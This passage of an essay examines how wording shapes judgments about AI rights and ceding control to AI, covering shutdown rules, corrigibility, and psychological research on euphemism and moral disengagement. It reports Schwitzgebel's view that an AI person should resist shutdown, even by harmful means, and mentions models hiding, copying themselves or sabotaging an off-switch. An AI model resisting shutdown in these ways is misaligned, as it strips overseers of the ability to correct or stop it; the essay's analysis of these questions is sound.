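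Bryson's rule against building AI that has interests is very close to Schwitzgebel's advice, although she used "slaves" as a recommendation and he used it as an accusation. They differ over what happens if somebody builds such a being anyway. Bryson's rule works well if manufacturers can choose whether their products have interests. But if experience can arise in a system that nobody designed to have it, a company may break her rule without knowing, and calling the system an artefact wouldn't stop it from suffering.

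Pope Leo XIV also maintains that AI systems are tools. On October 30, 2026, he addressed a meeting on the future of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark among the participants. In the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), which states that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm to "confront a faceless entity". In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) endorsed all five points of the speech.

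The warning about responsibility would hold even if the claim about experience were wrong. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses a family's mortgage. If the AI is a legal person, the bank can tell the family to sue the AI, which has no money. That would be unjust whether or not the AI has feelings. Something can also be a legal person without being a moral patient, or the reverse. A company is a legal person but feels nothing. A dog can suffer, and the law protects it from cruelty without letting it sign a contract.

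The claim about experience is harder to support. Leo has religious and philosophical grounds for it, but nobody can yet test it or its opposite. Calling AI a "tool" therefore assumes an answer, as calling it a "slave" does. His speech also repeated the encyclical's demand that AI be "disarmed", which describes an AI system as a weapon or a combatant. That image is close to literal for lethal autonomous weapons, which he wanted banned, but it would be misleading for a translation program.

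### One rule in three vocabularies

Suppose that a company has a rule that its model must accept being shut down. Three employees could describe it as follows:

- **In captivity words:** "We keep a slave and have brainwashed it into welcoming its own execution."
- **In engineering words:** "The model is corrigible and safely interruptible."
- **In plain words:** "When authorised staff tell the model to stop, it stops. It may object, but it doesn't hide, copy itself or sabotage the switch. We keep its weights and can start it again."

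Calling a shutdown an "execution" assumes that the model is a person and that stopping it is death. But one model may be running a million conversations at once, and the company ends most of them every day without anyone considering it an execution. If the weights survive, a shutdown is closer to general anaesthesia, and perhaps not even that if the model isn't conscious. Permanent deletion would be more serious for a system that had interests. Calling both "execution" obscures this difference, which an advocate for the model should care about more than anyone.

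Engineering terms also leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes research on corrigibility, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game as attempts to make AI agents value shutdown "in the same way that humans do", or at least be indifferent to it. The same research covers changes to an agent's reward function, which is its measure of success. "Corrigible" means open to correction, so it suggests that whoever makes the change is right. If the agent were a person, changing its reward function would mean rewriting what that person wanted. Critics make a similar criticism of the terms "alignment" and "safety".

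Plain wording leaves the moral question open and gives readers the facts they would need to answer it. It also lets them ask who counts as authorised, whether a court can give the order, and what happens to a model that objects. Schwitzgebel would oppose the rule for an AI person, since he thinks such a being should be inclined to resist shutdown, by harmful means if its treatment warranted them. Bryson would support the rule for any robot. They could debate the plainly worded rule without first agreeing on what the model is.

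As long as people can shut a model down, they stay at or below the third of the four steps from doing a task to holding authority that nobody can remove. If the company "frees" a model from the shutdown rule and the model is capable enough to protect itself, people can no longer take back whatever authority it holds. An assistant that manages a calendar holds little authority, but releasing a system that runs a country's electricity grid from "captivity" would put everyone who needs electricity in its power.

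### Better treatment and authority over people

Someone who believes a model may have interests can help it in many ways without giving it authority. A company could store the model's weights, keep promises made to it, avoid training methods that might cause distress, or let it leave an abusive conversation, an ability Anthropic gave some Claude models in August 2025. These measures limit what people do to the model, just as laws against cruelty to cows limit what people do to cows without giving the cows any authority.

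"Liberation" can mean treating an AI system more kindly or giving it authority to decide what happens to people. Because the word covers both, a listener who feels sorry for a mistreated chatbot can end up supporting its right to overrule the people who might switch it off. The same confusion can lead an opponent of AI rule to mock every proposal for kinder treatment as a step towards surrender, which would harm any system that can suffer.

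Some measures fall between the two. Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among Emma's wrongs because she has no say in the rules she lives under. "A say" could mean a complaints procedure, a human representative or a vote. Votes raise a problem that has not arisen with any human group. If a country with 50 million voters gave one vote to every running copy of a model, a company could gain a majority by starting 60 million copies over a weekend. Property could create a similar problem more slowly, since AI systems that could own and invest without limit might eventually buy most of what people need.

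Schwitzgebel wants an AI that is an equal, one that insists on its rightful turn with the library books and leaves others theirs. That equality depends partly on nobody being strong enough to take all the books. A superintelligence with a right to resist shutdown might still share them, but people would be relying on its good character, as the subjects of a kind king do.

Supporters of AI rights can reply that slaveholders also predicted disaster if the people they enslaved went free. That prediction was false and served the slaveholders' interests. The comparison is weak as an argument about danger, because emancipation gave people a freedom that others already had and put nobody under their rule, and freed people couldn't copy themselves or outthink every legislature. It is stronger as a warning about letting those with a stake in the answer judge. A company that sells a model's work has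 a financial reason to conclude that the model doesn't mind, and Bradley and Saad suspect that such a company would have more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

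## How soft wording changes the judgment of listeners

A mild word for ceding control matters in politics only if people who hear it judge the proposal differently from people who hear a plain description. Psychologists have studied this question for other acts, such as bribery, torture and firing employees. They usually write two descriptions of the same act, show each to a different group and compare the answers. If the groups disagree even though the facts are the same, the wording has produced a framing effect. But keeping the facts the same is hard, because many euphemisms also tell people less about the act.

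### Emily's workplace

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 1,906 US residents. Alexander Walker had noticed that political opponents would call the same protesters "activists" or "extremists", and he wondered how much the choice of word affected what people thought.

His team wrote two versions of short statements about what somebody did, one with a disagreeable term and the other with an agreeable term of related meaning. In one pair, Emily works at a "slaughterhouse" or at a "meat processing plant". Other pairs set "torture" against "enhanced interrogation" and "killing" against "neutralizing". In the first two studies, participants rated how far they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. They judged the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable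 terms.

The fourth study tested whether vagueness explained the difference. Some participants received factual details of the event along with the statement, while others received only the statement. The details reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it. Walker concluded from this that people who want to protect themselves from slanted wording should learn more about the event (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*).

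These studies compared agreeable terms with disagreeable ones but included no neutral term, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the gap. This hardly matters for "torture", which many people would call the plain term. It matters more for "activists" and "extremists", which may each shift opinion in opposite directions. Comparing "stewardship" with "surrender" in the same way would not show how much each word had affected listeners' judgment.

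The agreeable terms may also have changed what participants believed had happened. Some meat processing plants don't slaughter animals and only make sausages from carcasses that arrive by lorry. Given what they had read, participants could reasonably imagine Emily packing sausages rather than killing pigs, and judge her less harshly.

Participants considered both kinds of description largely truthful and easy to tell apart from lies. In the third study, they rated people who used either kind of term as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. A listener who catches a liar can point to the false statement. An official who says "enhanced interrogation" has what Walker calls plausible deniability, because he has made no false statement of that kind and can tell anyone who objects that this was the name of the programme.

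Although participants trusted speakers who used euphemisms more than liars, the finding doesn't mean that listeners trust a euphemism as much as plain speech. Walker also told Kara-Yakoubian that participants didn't know who had made the statements, so they couldn't take the speaker's interests into account. Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are listening to a company's press officer or to its critics.

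Walker's dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), also examines political loyalties. It reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, including the earlier ones. Some participants read a speaker's description of a change to voting rules. The speaker said the change would "expand voting rights", which is the wording liberals prefer, "reduce election security", which conservatives prefer, or, in a non-partisan version, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans rated speakers who used their own side's wording as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the non-partisan version. They rated speakers who used the other side's wording as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded.

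A slanted term can therefore improve a speaker's reputation among allies and damage it among opponents. A speaker who talks mostly to allies has little reason to choose the neutral term, even though it would give them more information. The slanted terms also widened the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about the events themselves.

### Six things a company did

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, compared soft terms with plain ones. They recruited 680 people through a French website for paid online tasks and randomly assigned them to four groups of 170. Two groups read about six bad things companies had done, one group in plain words and the other in euphemisms. The other two groups read about six good things in the same two styles. Everyone rated how ethical each action was, from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical),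 and said whether they would sign a petition about it. The table gives the results for the bad actions.

| Plain version | Soft version | Mean rating, plain and soft | Would sign a petition against it, plain and soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted a river | "Discharged effluents" into it | 1.18 and 1.08 | 84% and 84% |
| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread "biosolids" on it | 2.35 and 3.18 | 48% and 35% |
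| Fired several employees | Invited them to continue their careers in "more promising sectors" | 3.52 and 4.71 | 11% and 6% |
| Paid public officials a €200,000 bribe to win a contract | Paid them a "soft commission" of €200,000 | 1.56 and 2.00 | 53% and 50% |
| Signed a contract with a supplier that employs young children | The supplier hires "young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 and 1.76 | 80% and 65% |
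| Used "strategic moral harassment" to make employees resign without compensation | "Had to highly increase several professional constraints", after which employees left by "voluntary termination" | 1.11 and 3.00 | 81% and 28% |

The soft version raised the ratings of five of the six actions. The rating of the river example fell slightly, perhaps because a company can pollute a river by accident, whereas "discharged effluents" sounds deliberate.

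The harassment result is by far the largest but the least reliable as a test of wording. In the plain version, the company torments its staff on purpose to save money. In the soft version, it "had to" increase the demands on them, and there is no mention of the compensation it avoided paying. Many readers of the soft version probably never realised that the company wanted anybody to leave, so they may have judged fairly based on the different facts they were given.

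The two bribery descriptions are much closer in content. Both give the sum, the contract and the fact that the money went to the officials who awarded it. The soft version raised the rating by 0.44 points, the smallest of the five increases, and petition signatures fell from 53% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pairs like this one alone would have suggested that euphemism has a modest influence. The larger effects came with words that hid more, such as "biosolids", which tells most people very little about what is on the field.

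The softer wording also changed opinions more reliably than it changed what people said they would do. A simple comparison found a clear fall in willingness to sign petitions against sewage sludge, child labour and harassment, but not against the other three practices. Few people wanted to sign a petition against firing employees in the first place, so the euphemism had little opposition to reduce.

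Companies also use inflated language about their good deeds, and the study found higher ratings there too. A company scored 5.36 when described as one that "does not spread sewage sludge" and 6.37 when described as one that "goes beyond regulations by refraining from contaminating agricultural lands" with waste. But the second description makes the sludge sound worse and adds that the law didn't require the company to avoid it, so readers had a reason to give the company more credit.

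Farrow and colleagues expected the soft wording to fail with people who think companies are generally hypocritical. It worked about as well on them as on everyone else, with one exception among the good deeds. Distrusting companies apparently doesn't help someone notice that a particular phrase leaves something out. However, the respondents may not have been typical of people in France, and they answered questions about unnamed companies and imaginary petitions. They also read each description only once, without hearing from a trade union or newspaper that might have put it differently.

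### Bribery and fraud after a correction

In most real scandals, someone describes the act more plainly. A newspaper reports that the "facilitation payment" was a bribe, and readers can then revise their opinion. In *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, Stanley and Neck (2024) tested how well such corrections work. Their studies covered bribery and fraud and had 3,081 participants in total.

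Participants judged wrongdoing by other people. Those who read a soft label for the offence considered it less severe than those who read a direct one did, and they were less keen to punish the offender. Stanley and Neck conclude that the soft label weakened the wish to punish by making the offence seem less severe.

They also told some participants the direct terms behind the soft labels. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, because participants didn't adjust their judgments far enough. Someone who first heard a soft term for a payment and then learned that it was a bribe remained more lenient than someone who had heard "bribe" from the start. A critic who explains a euphemism can therefore expect to undo only part of its influence.

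The participants were judging strangers and lost nothing by being lenient. A juror who hears lawyers argue for two weeks about whether a payment was a bribe has far more time to adjust for the wording, and someone whose business lost a contract because of the payment would have more reason to.

### Two questions about dying

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about doctors and dying in two ways for decades. *Three in Four Americans Support Euthanasia* (Moore, 2005) describes a May 2005 poll that put one question to 516 adults and the other to 489. Both questions concerned a patient with an incurable disease. The first asked whether doctors should be allowed to "end the patient's life by some painless means" if the patient and the patient's family requested it. The second asked whether doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient was living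 in severe pain and requested it.

Support was 75% for the first version and 58% for the second. Each half of the sample had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the real gap could plausibly have been from 10 to 24 points.

The questions differ in more than the word "suicide". Only the first mentions painless means and the family's agreement, which should raise support for it relative to the second. Severe pain, mentioned only in the second, should have the opposite effect. The questions also concern different procedures, as Gallup noted in reporting its 2018 results. In euthanasia someone else gives the lethal drug, while in doctor-assisted suicide the patient takes it, so a person can consistently approve of one and not the other.

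The difference between the procedures doesn't easily explain the result, though. Some US states allow patients to take a lethal drug that a doctor has prescribed, but none allows a doctor to give it. If respondents had been judging the procedures as legislators do, the second question should have received more support. It received less, and the word "suicide" is a likely reason. The first question is hardly a euphemism, since it openly describes the doctor ending the patient's life. The gap may therefore be due more to the harshness of "suicide" than to any reassurance from soft wording.

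The gap also varied by group. Among evangelical Christians, 61% supported the first version and 32% the second, compared with 85% and 76% among people who seldom or never went to church. The groups within each half of the sample were small, so these numbers are rough, but the pattern makes sense because the word "suicide" should matter most to people who already believe that suicide is a sin. Yi's article on Gallup's 2024 poll, *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, notes the word's social and religious stigma and reports that only 22% of Americans consider suicide morally acceptable.

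The wording has also mattered less in some years. The gap was about 20 points when Gallup first asked both questions in 1996, but in 2004 roughly two-thirds agreed with either version (Gallup, 2004). A year later the gap was 17 points, and in 2024 it was five (71% and 66%). By then 11 US jurisdictions had legalised doctor-assisted suicide, and many Americans had read about actual cases. Greater familiarity may have weakened the word's effect, as the factual details did in Walker's fourth study, although opinion could also have shifted for other reasons.

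### Wall Street and Community

The best-known evidence that a name can change behaviour comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published two experiments in 2004 in which American students and Israeli pilots played several rounds. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but some players were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game".

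American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when a game was called the "Community Game" as when it had another name, according to the summary in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*. Before the experiments, other people used particular players' reputations to predict how they would behave. These predictions didn't distinguish the players who cooperated from those who defected, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

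Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* lists two that also compared a community name with a financial one, and a 1974 experiment in which players cooperated more when they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining".

This is strong evidence that names matter, but weaker evidence about euphemism, because "Community Game" gives each player a clue about what the other will do rather than making defection sound less harmful. A player who expects her partner to cooperate has more reason to cooperate herself, so she could respond to the name without any change in her values. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, describe an earlier model that explains the effect this way by assuming that the name changes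 players' beliefs about their opponents' altruism.

Researchers can test this with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to take what she is given. The dictator doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do, so if names work only by changing such guesses, they should have no effect here. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2012 study in which superficial labels made no difference to dictators. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) found that describing choices as giving or taking changed what people did when two players' decisions affected each other, but not what dictators did.

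Stronger words do seem to affect choices in the dictator game. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo ran six versions that differed only in the labels for the available actions, which ranged from stealing to donating. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that people's generosity depended significantly on the label. A dictator may learn nothing useful from a bland title like "Community Game", while the word "steal" reminds him of the rule against what he is about to do.

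*Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes two more experiments that come closer to euphemism. One used the ultimatum game, where a player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, in which case both lose money. Players turned down low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money was the same either way, but only the second phrase refers to the proposer's loss. In the other experiment, people who scored high on honesty and humility in a personality test could be tempted to accept a bribe if it was presented as a "cooperation act".

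### What happens in the listener

A soft word could produce these results in several ways, which would call for different remedies. The simplest is that listeners transfer the word's good or bad associations to the act. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review evidence that this can happen even with words that seem neutral. English speakers, for example, use "cause" mostly for unpleasant things, such as accidents and cancer. People were therefore more likely to infer that "endocrination", an imaginary medical outcome, was bad if they read that something "caused" it than if they read that something "produced" it.

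Nobody could have pictured the harm of endocrination or remembered facts about it, so the associations of the verb "caused" were enough to move judgment. This shift can be rational, because if speakers usually say "caused" about bad outcomes, their choice of the word is some evidence that the outcome is bad. Similarly, *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, a 2026 study, found that the label "victim" changed how a substantial proportion of people judged five moral disputes. It explains this partly by what readers infer from a speaker's choice of words. People's existing attitudes still strongly predicted their judgments.

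A second possibility is that listeners fill gaps charitably. Someone who reads that a company "increased professional constraints" has to imagine what it did. If she imagines longer hours and a stricter dress code, she will judge the company mildly. If this explanation is right, details should weaken the effect of the soft wording because they leave less to imagine, and the effect did weaken when Walker's team supplied them. It didn't disappear, so charitable guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, unless the details still left participants some room to guess.

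The third possibility is that the listener knows what happened but doesn't picture it. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?*, an article by an animal advocacy research group, cites a finding that people felt less empathy for cows when they read that farmers had "harvested" them than when they read "slaughtered" or "killed". Most of those readers presumably knew that the cows had been killed in each case. Farrow and colleagues cite a related experiment where people judged the same stories of wrongdoing less severely when they read them in a foreign language, apparently because the foreign words brought fewer feelings and moral rules to mind. If euphemisms work this way, showing listeners a photograph of the act might help more than giving them more information about it.

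In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) used electrodes to record the brain activity of 38 people as they read 40 short scenes, each in a blunt, a soft and an innocent version. In one scene, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status. The blunt versions used words such as "lie", and the soft ones used words such as "conceal". Participants rated the severity of each violation from 0 to 5.

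The average rating was 4.09 for the blunt versions, 3.61 for the soft ones and 0.74 for the innocent ones. Softening a word therefore closed about a seventh of the gap in ratings between a serious violation and an innocent act, and readers still condemned the softly worded acts. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less affected than others, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 38.

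When the researchers controlled for each word's length, frequency, and how pleasant and emotionally arousing it was on its own, the gap between blunt and soft versions shrank only from 0.48 to about 0.43 points. This is evidence against the idea that soft words work mainly by being nicer. The brain recordings are consistent with this. Activity linked to recognising a word's meaning, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, didn't reliably differ between the two versions, but a later response did. Researchers associate that later response with fitting a word into the wider situation. Readers seem to have understood "lie" and "conceal" equally easily, and to have responded differently when they worked out what the donor had done.

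That would fit charitable guessing better than simple association, but it is far from proof. The innocent versions also produced a larger late response than the soft ones, which would be odd if the response measured condemnation. Gorodnicheva and colleagues suggest that innocent scenes stood out because most of the others described bad behaviour. "Lie" and "conceal" also differ slightly in meaning, since a donor can conceal his status by keeping quiet. Readers who thought this slightly less bad than a spoken lie may have been responding to that difference rather than to the softer wording.

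None of these processes alone easily explains the results of Stanley and Neck's correction studies. Once participants learned that a soft label meant bribery, they had the direct term, with its bad associations, and less to guess about, yet they remained more lenient. Part of the effect may therefore come from people revising their first impression too little, just as a buyer who sees a high asking price may still offer too much after learning that the house is worth less. If so, whoever describes an act first has an advantage that a later, more accurate description doesn't fully cancel. The advantage has limits. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

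### Familiar acts with agreed harms

Listeners already have plain words for bribery, fraud, torture and workplace harassment, and a fair idea of what each involves, so they can often work out what a euphemism stands for. Most people also agree that these acts are wrong. In the French study, the plain descriptions of harassment, child labour and river pollution all scored below 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. When a soft word raises such a score, researchers have good reason to say it misled somebody.

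No society has ceded control to AI, so an experimenter can't supply the facts of the event, as Walker's team did, and can offer only a forecast that experts would dispute. Without those facts, listeners could depend more on the wording. But "handover" doesn't replace an established word for something that nearly everyone condemns, as "soft commission" replaces "bribe", and a euphemism may have less effect when people haven't already decided that the act is bad.

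Doctor-assisted dying is a closer comparison, because people disagree about whether it is wrong. But everyone knows what death is and that it can't be reversed, while a voter who hears about "AI stewardship" may not know whether parliament could take the power back. If she approves of "stewardship" and her neighbour rejects "AI rule", the wording may have biased one of them, or the two voters may have made different guesses about what parliament could do.

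## How soft wording eases the conscience of those who use it

People who use a soft word also hear it, and it may change how they judge what they are doing. The psychologist Albert Bandura included this possibility in a general theory of how ordinary people come to do harm. It matters for AI because the engineers and executives best placed to cede control on everyone's behalf talk about the subject every day, mostly with one another.

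### How people switch off self-condemnation

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) first describes how conscience normally works. People acquire moral standards as they grow up and compare their own conduct with them. They expect to think badly of themselves if they fall short, and this expectation restrains them. A cashier who could take £20 unseen leaves it in the till because she knows she would feel guilty afterwards.

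Moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people keep their standards inactive, which let them do harm without giving those standards up. He lists eight: justifying the harm on moral grounds, labelling it with euphemisms, comparing it with something worse, shifting responsibility to an authority, spreading responsibility across a group, ignoring or distorting the consequences, dehumanising the victims, and blaming them.

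The first three change how a person sees the act itself. Bandura considers them the most powerful when combined, because someone who has redescribed a harmful act as a worthy one can take pride in doing it well.

Euphemistic labelling renames the harmful act. Bandura describes several varieties, which resemble the techniques that keep a listener uninformed. Soldiers "waste" people, and bomber crews "service the target", which makes bombing sound like utility work. Other speakers leave out their own role in causing the harm. Bandura's comic example is a driver who told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and struck his car as he tried to swerve out of its way. A third variety borrows the jargon of a respectable activity. Richard Nixon's aides called their criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and the conspirators "team players".

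Bandura describes a prison guard who helped gas 126 convicts. The guard strapped their legs to the chair and received an extra $35 each time, which he called "a lot of money for baby-sitting". At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but eventually, he said, "it was just another job."

The guard's story doesn't establish how much the word helped ease his conscience. He also had a small part in a divided task, and he told himself he wasn't the executioner because he never pulled the trigger. He may have begun to say "baby-sitting" only after the work had stopped troubling him, in which case the joke resulted from his numbness. An experiment can separate these possibilities better than an interview.

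### Aggression presented as a game

Bandura writes that people behave "much more cruelly" when an assault has a sanitised name than when it is called aggression. His evidence is an experiment that Edward Diener and four colleagues published in 1975. Participants could be physically aggressive towards another person, and they were more aggressive when the researchers presented this as a game. Bandura describes the experiment in one sentence and gives no figures, so his readers can't tell how large the difference was.

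The word "game" may also have changed what participants believed about the facts, as some of the soft wordings tested on listeners did. People who play a game have usually agreed to it, and its rules limit injuries. If participants assumed this, their consciences may have been working normally.

The reason for the effect was also unclear. The experiment was part of research on deindividuation, a state in which people supposedly lose their sense of individuality and so lose their inhibitions. Two years later, Diener (1977) reviewed that research in *Deindividuation* and concluded that it had not confirmed that the state releases antisocial behaviour.

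Bandura's own experiment comes closer to changing only the words, although the words described the victims and not the act. Participants supervised a group of people solving problems and could punish poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks of varying strength. Some heard that the group had admirable human qualities, some heard it compared to animals, and some heard neither. Supervisors gave the strongest shocks to the people described as animals.

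In the same experiment, supervisors who were personally responsible for punishing humanised people rarely made excuses for the punishment and uniformly disapproved of it. Those who shared responsibility for punishing dehumanised people often justified what they did, and supervisors who made such excuses punished more harshly. Bandura's theory predicts this pattern, though harsher supervisors also had more to excuse.

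In both experiments, the researchers chose the words, and the participants heard them and then acted. The results therefore can't show that people who choose a soft word for their own work will feel easier about it.

### "Cheating" and "being a cheater"

*When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (Bryan, Adams and Monin, 2013) reports three experiments that looked more directly at how people protect a good opinion of themselves. It starts from the observation that people who cheat a little tell themselves it doesn't make them dishonest. A noun such as "cheater" should make that harder to believe, because it describes the person.

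In the first experiment, a student asked people on campus to think of a number from one to ten. They would get $5 if it was even. Most people think of an odd number, so a group that reported many even ones was probably lying. Some participants heard in the instructions that the study was about how common "cheating" is, and others that it was about how common "cheaters" are. An even number was claimed by 14 of the 27 people who heard "cheating" and 6 of the 26 who heard "cheaters". The rate in the "cheaters" group was close to that among people who had no money at stake.

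The other two experiments took place online, where nobody was watching. Participants tossed a coin ten times and received $1 for each head they reported. Some read the instruction "Please don't cheat" and others read "Please don't be a cheater". An honest group should average about five heads.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, repeated the third experiment in Japan with nearly eight times as many people. They had published their plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The table gives the average number of heads in each group.

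| Experiment | People | "Don't be a cheater" | "Don't cheat" | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues, second | 79 | 4.88 | 5.49 | not included |
| Bryan and colleagues, third | 99 | 5.23 | 6.22 | 6.31 |
| Guo and colleagues | 768 | 4.86 | 5.22 | 5.33 |

The pattern was the same in Japan. "Don't cheat" worked no better than saying nothing, and the group that read "Don't be a cheater" reported about as many heads as chance would produce. But the difference between the two wordings shrank from about one head to about a third of a head, worth less than four yen to each participant. Relative to the spread of the answers, the effect was less than a third of its original size. An Israeli team, Tamar Savir and Eyal Gamliel, ran five experiments and also found a small effect in the same direction as the original.

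The direct replications have succeeded, but they suggest that the effect is much smaller than the American experiments found. Later studies did not reproduce two related findings. In a 2008 experiment, people cheated less on number puzzles after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, claiming 1.45 fewer solutions than people who had recalled books from school. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, and those who had recalled the commandments claimed slightly more solutions than those who had recalled books. Bryan had also found that asking people about being "a voter" raised turnout more than asking them about voting, but a large field experiment later failed to find this effect. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan et al., 2019), he and two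 colleagues replied that the choices replicators make can produce a false failure.

The noun "cheater" may also fail to deter the people most likely to cheat. Leister's dissertation, *Organization of Self-Knowledge Predicts Unethical Behavior* (2015), used the same coin task to compare people who face unflattering facts about themselves with people who compartmentalize such facts. The second group was more dishonest, and the gap was widest when the instructions mentioned a "cheater".

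The studies of "cheating" and "cheater" test one step in Bandura's theory, the link between what people do and what they think of themselves, though neither word is a euphemism. Monin concluded that "the audience we care a lot about is ourselves", as Krakovsky (2012) reported for Stanford's business school. If that is right, a euphemism could help a speaker by making the act seem less connected to the person who does it.

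The vocabulary of ceding control makes it easy to separate the act from the person doing it. Someone who cheats is a cheater, but English has no everyday noun for a person who helps to bring about a "transition". "Handoverist" refers to someone's opinion, whatever her job is. An engineer can therefore describe the whole process without naming her own part in it. It is unclear whether this affects her decisions, because a coin game played for a few yen is weak evidence about how people act in their careers.

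### The language of nuclear strategy

Some people learn the soft word as part of their training when they enter a profession, rather than choosing it themselves. The feminist scholar Carol Cohn observed this among American experts on nuclear war and described it in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987).

Cohn spent two weeks at a summer programme where men calmly discussed nuclear war. She wrote that she became obsessed with the question "How can they think this way?", and she stayed on at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control to find out. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she recounted that the experts said "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities and "collateral damage" when they meant dead people. They also spoke of "clean bombs", which she took to imply that radiation is the only dirty part of killing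 people.

Her most important observation was that once she had learned the experts' language, she could no longer say what she had come to say. She had learned it because they treated her as ignorant or naive when she asked questions in ordinary English. She found that she enjoyed using it, and they began to take her seriously. But the vocabulary had no real word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. She could discuss whether one side's missiles would survive an attack by the other's, but a question about the people the missiles would hit sounded like a change of subject.

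Unlike the prison guard, who needed relief from something he had done, a young analyst who learned to say "countervalue" had harmed nobody. He learned the vocabulary before he felt any guilt, and it may have prevented the thoughts that would have made him feel guilty. Cohn also thought that the language let its speakers imagine themselves as planners who use the weapons, and seldom as people the weapons fall on.

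Cohn's study is limited because it relies on one person's observations. She disliked nuclear strategy before she arrived, she had no comparison group, and people who are comfortable discussing mass death may be more likely to choose that career. Specialists also need technical terms, and a surgeon who had to picture a patient's children before every incision might operate less well. Career choice doesn't explain the change Cohn noticed in herself as easily, because she hadn't come to join the profession and she resisted the effect as it happened.

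AI companies have a professional vocabulary too. Staff can ask whether a model is corrigible, or how much of the research loop it runs, and colleagues will recognise the questions as competent. "Who is allowed to refuse the transition?" is harder to ask in a technical meeting, because it can't be answered by measurement and nobody in the room is responsible for it. The comparison with Cohn's experts is limited, however, because the vocabulary hasn't stopped employees from raising the question. The disputes of late 2026 took place partly inside the companies and in plain language.

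### Kulveit on ideas that bring relief

In the October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the idea that AI should replace humanity might spread. His explanation does not depend on a guilty act or professional training. Memetics studies which ideas get copied, somewhat as biologists study which genes do.

Kulveit begins with five discomforts felt by people who build AI or watch its progress:

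- Many builders know the argument that AI could escape human control, and they are speeding it up anyway. Hardly anyone can bear to be the villain of their own story.
- Even if nothing goes badly wrong, people may lose their relevance and see machines surpass their achievements, which is sad to think about.
- The possibility of a catastrophe that ends everything of value is dreadful, so people want either to play it down or to see it differently.
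- Nobody wants to be on the losing side of history.
- For several centuries technology has mostly made life better, and it is hard to fit a dangerous technology into that experience.

These are cases of cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding conflicting beliefs. Kulveit expects the strain to be greatest among people who work near the most advanced AI, and to grow as such systems get closer. An idea would relieve it only if it let builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

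Many existing ideas can supply these assurances. If humans are cruel and irrational apes, losing them is less sad. If preferring humans to digital minds is a prejudice like racism, someone who welcomes AI rule is continuing the work of the civil rights movement. Describing AIs as humanity's children makes a defeat look like an inheritance. If the outcome is inevitable, no one is to blame for it. Kulveit also sees similarities to the Italian Futurists, who glorified power and speed, and some of whom became fascists.

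The resulting doctrine can arise without anyone designing it. People combine ideas they have heard, repeat the combinations that make them feel better and forget the rest, so over time the comforting versions are the ones that stay in circulation. This would happen whether the doctrine was true or false, which is why Kulveit thinks its popularity is poor evidence of its merits.

Suppose a listener thinks AI rule is as likely to turn out well as badly, and then a builder tells her it will turn out well. If 60% of builders would say so when it was true and only 10% when it was false, she should now be about 86% confident. But if 50% would say so even when it was false, because they need the comfort, she should be only about 55% confident, so the builder's claim gives her almost no evidence even if he is sincere.

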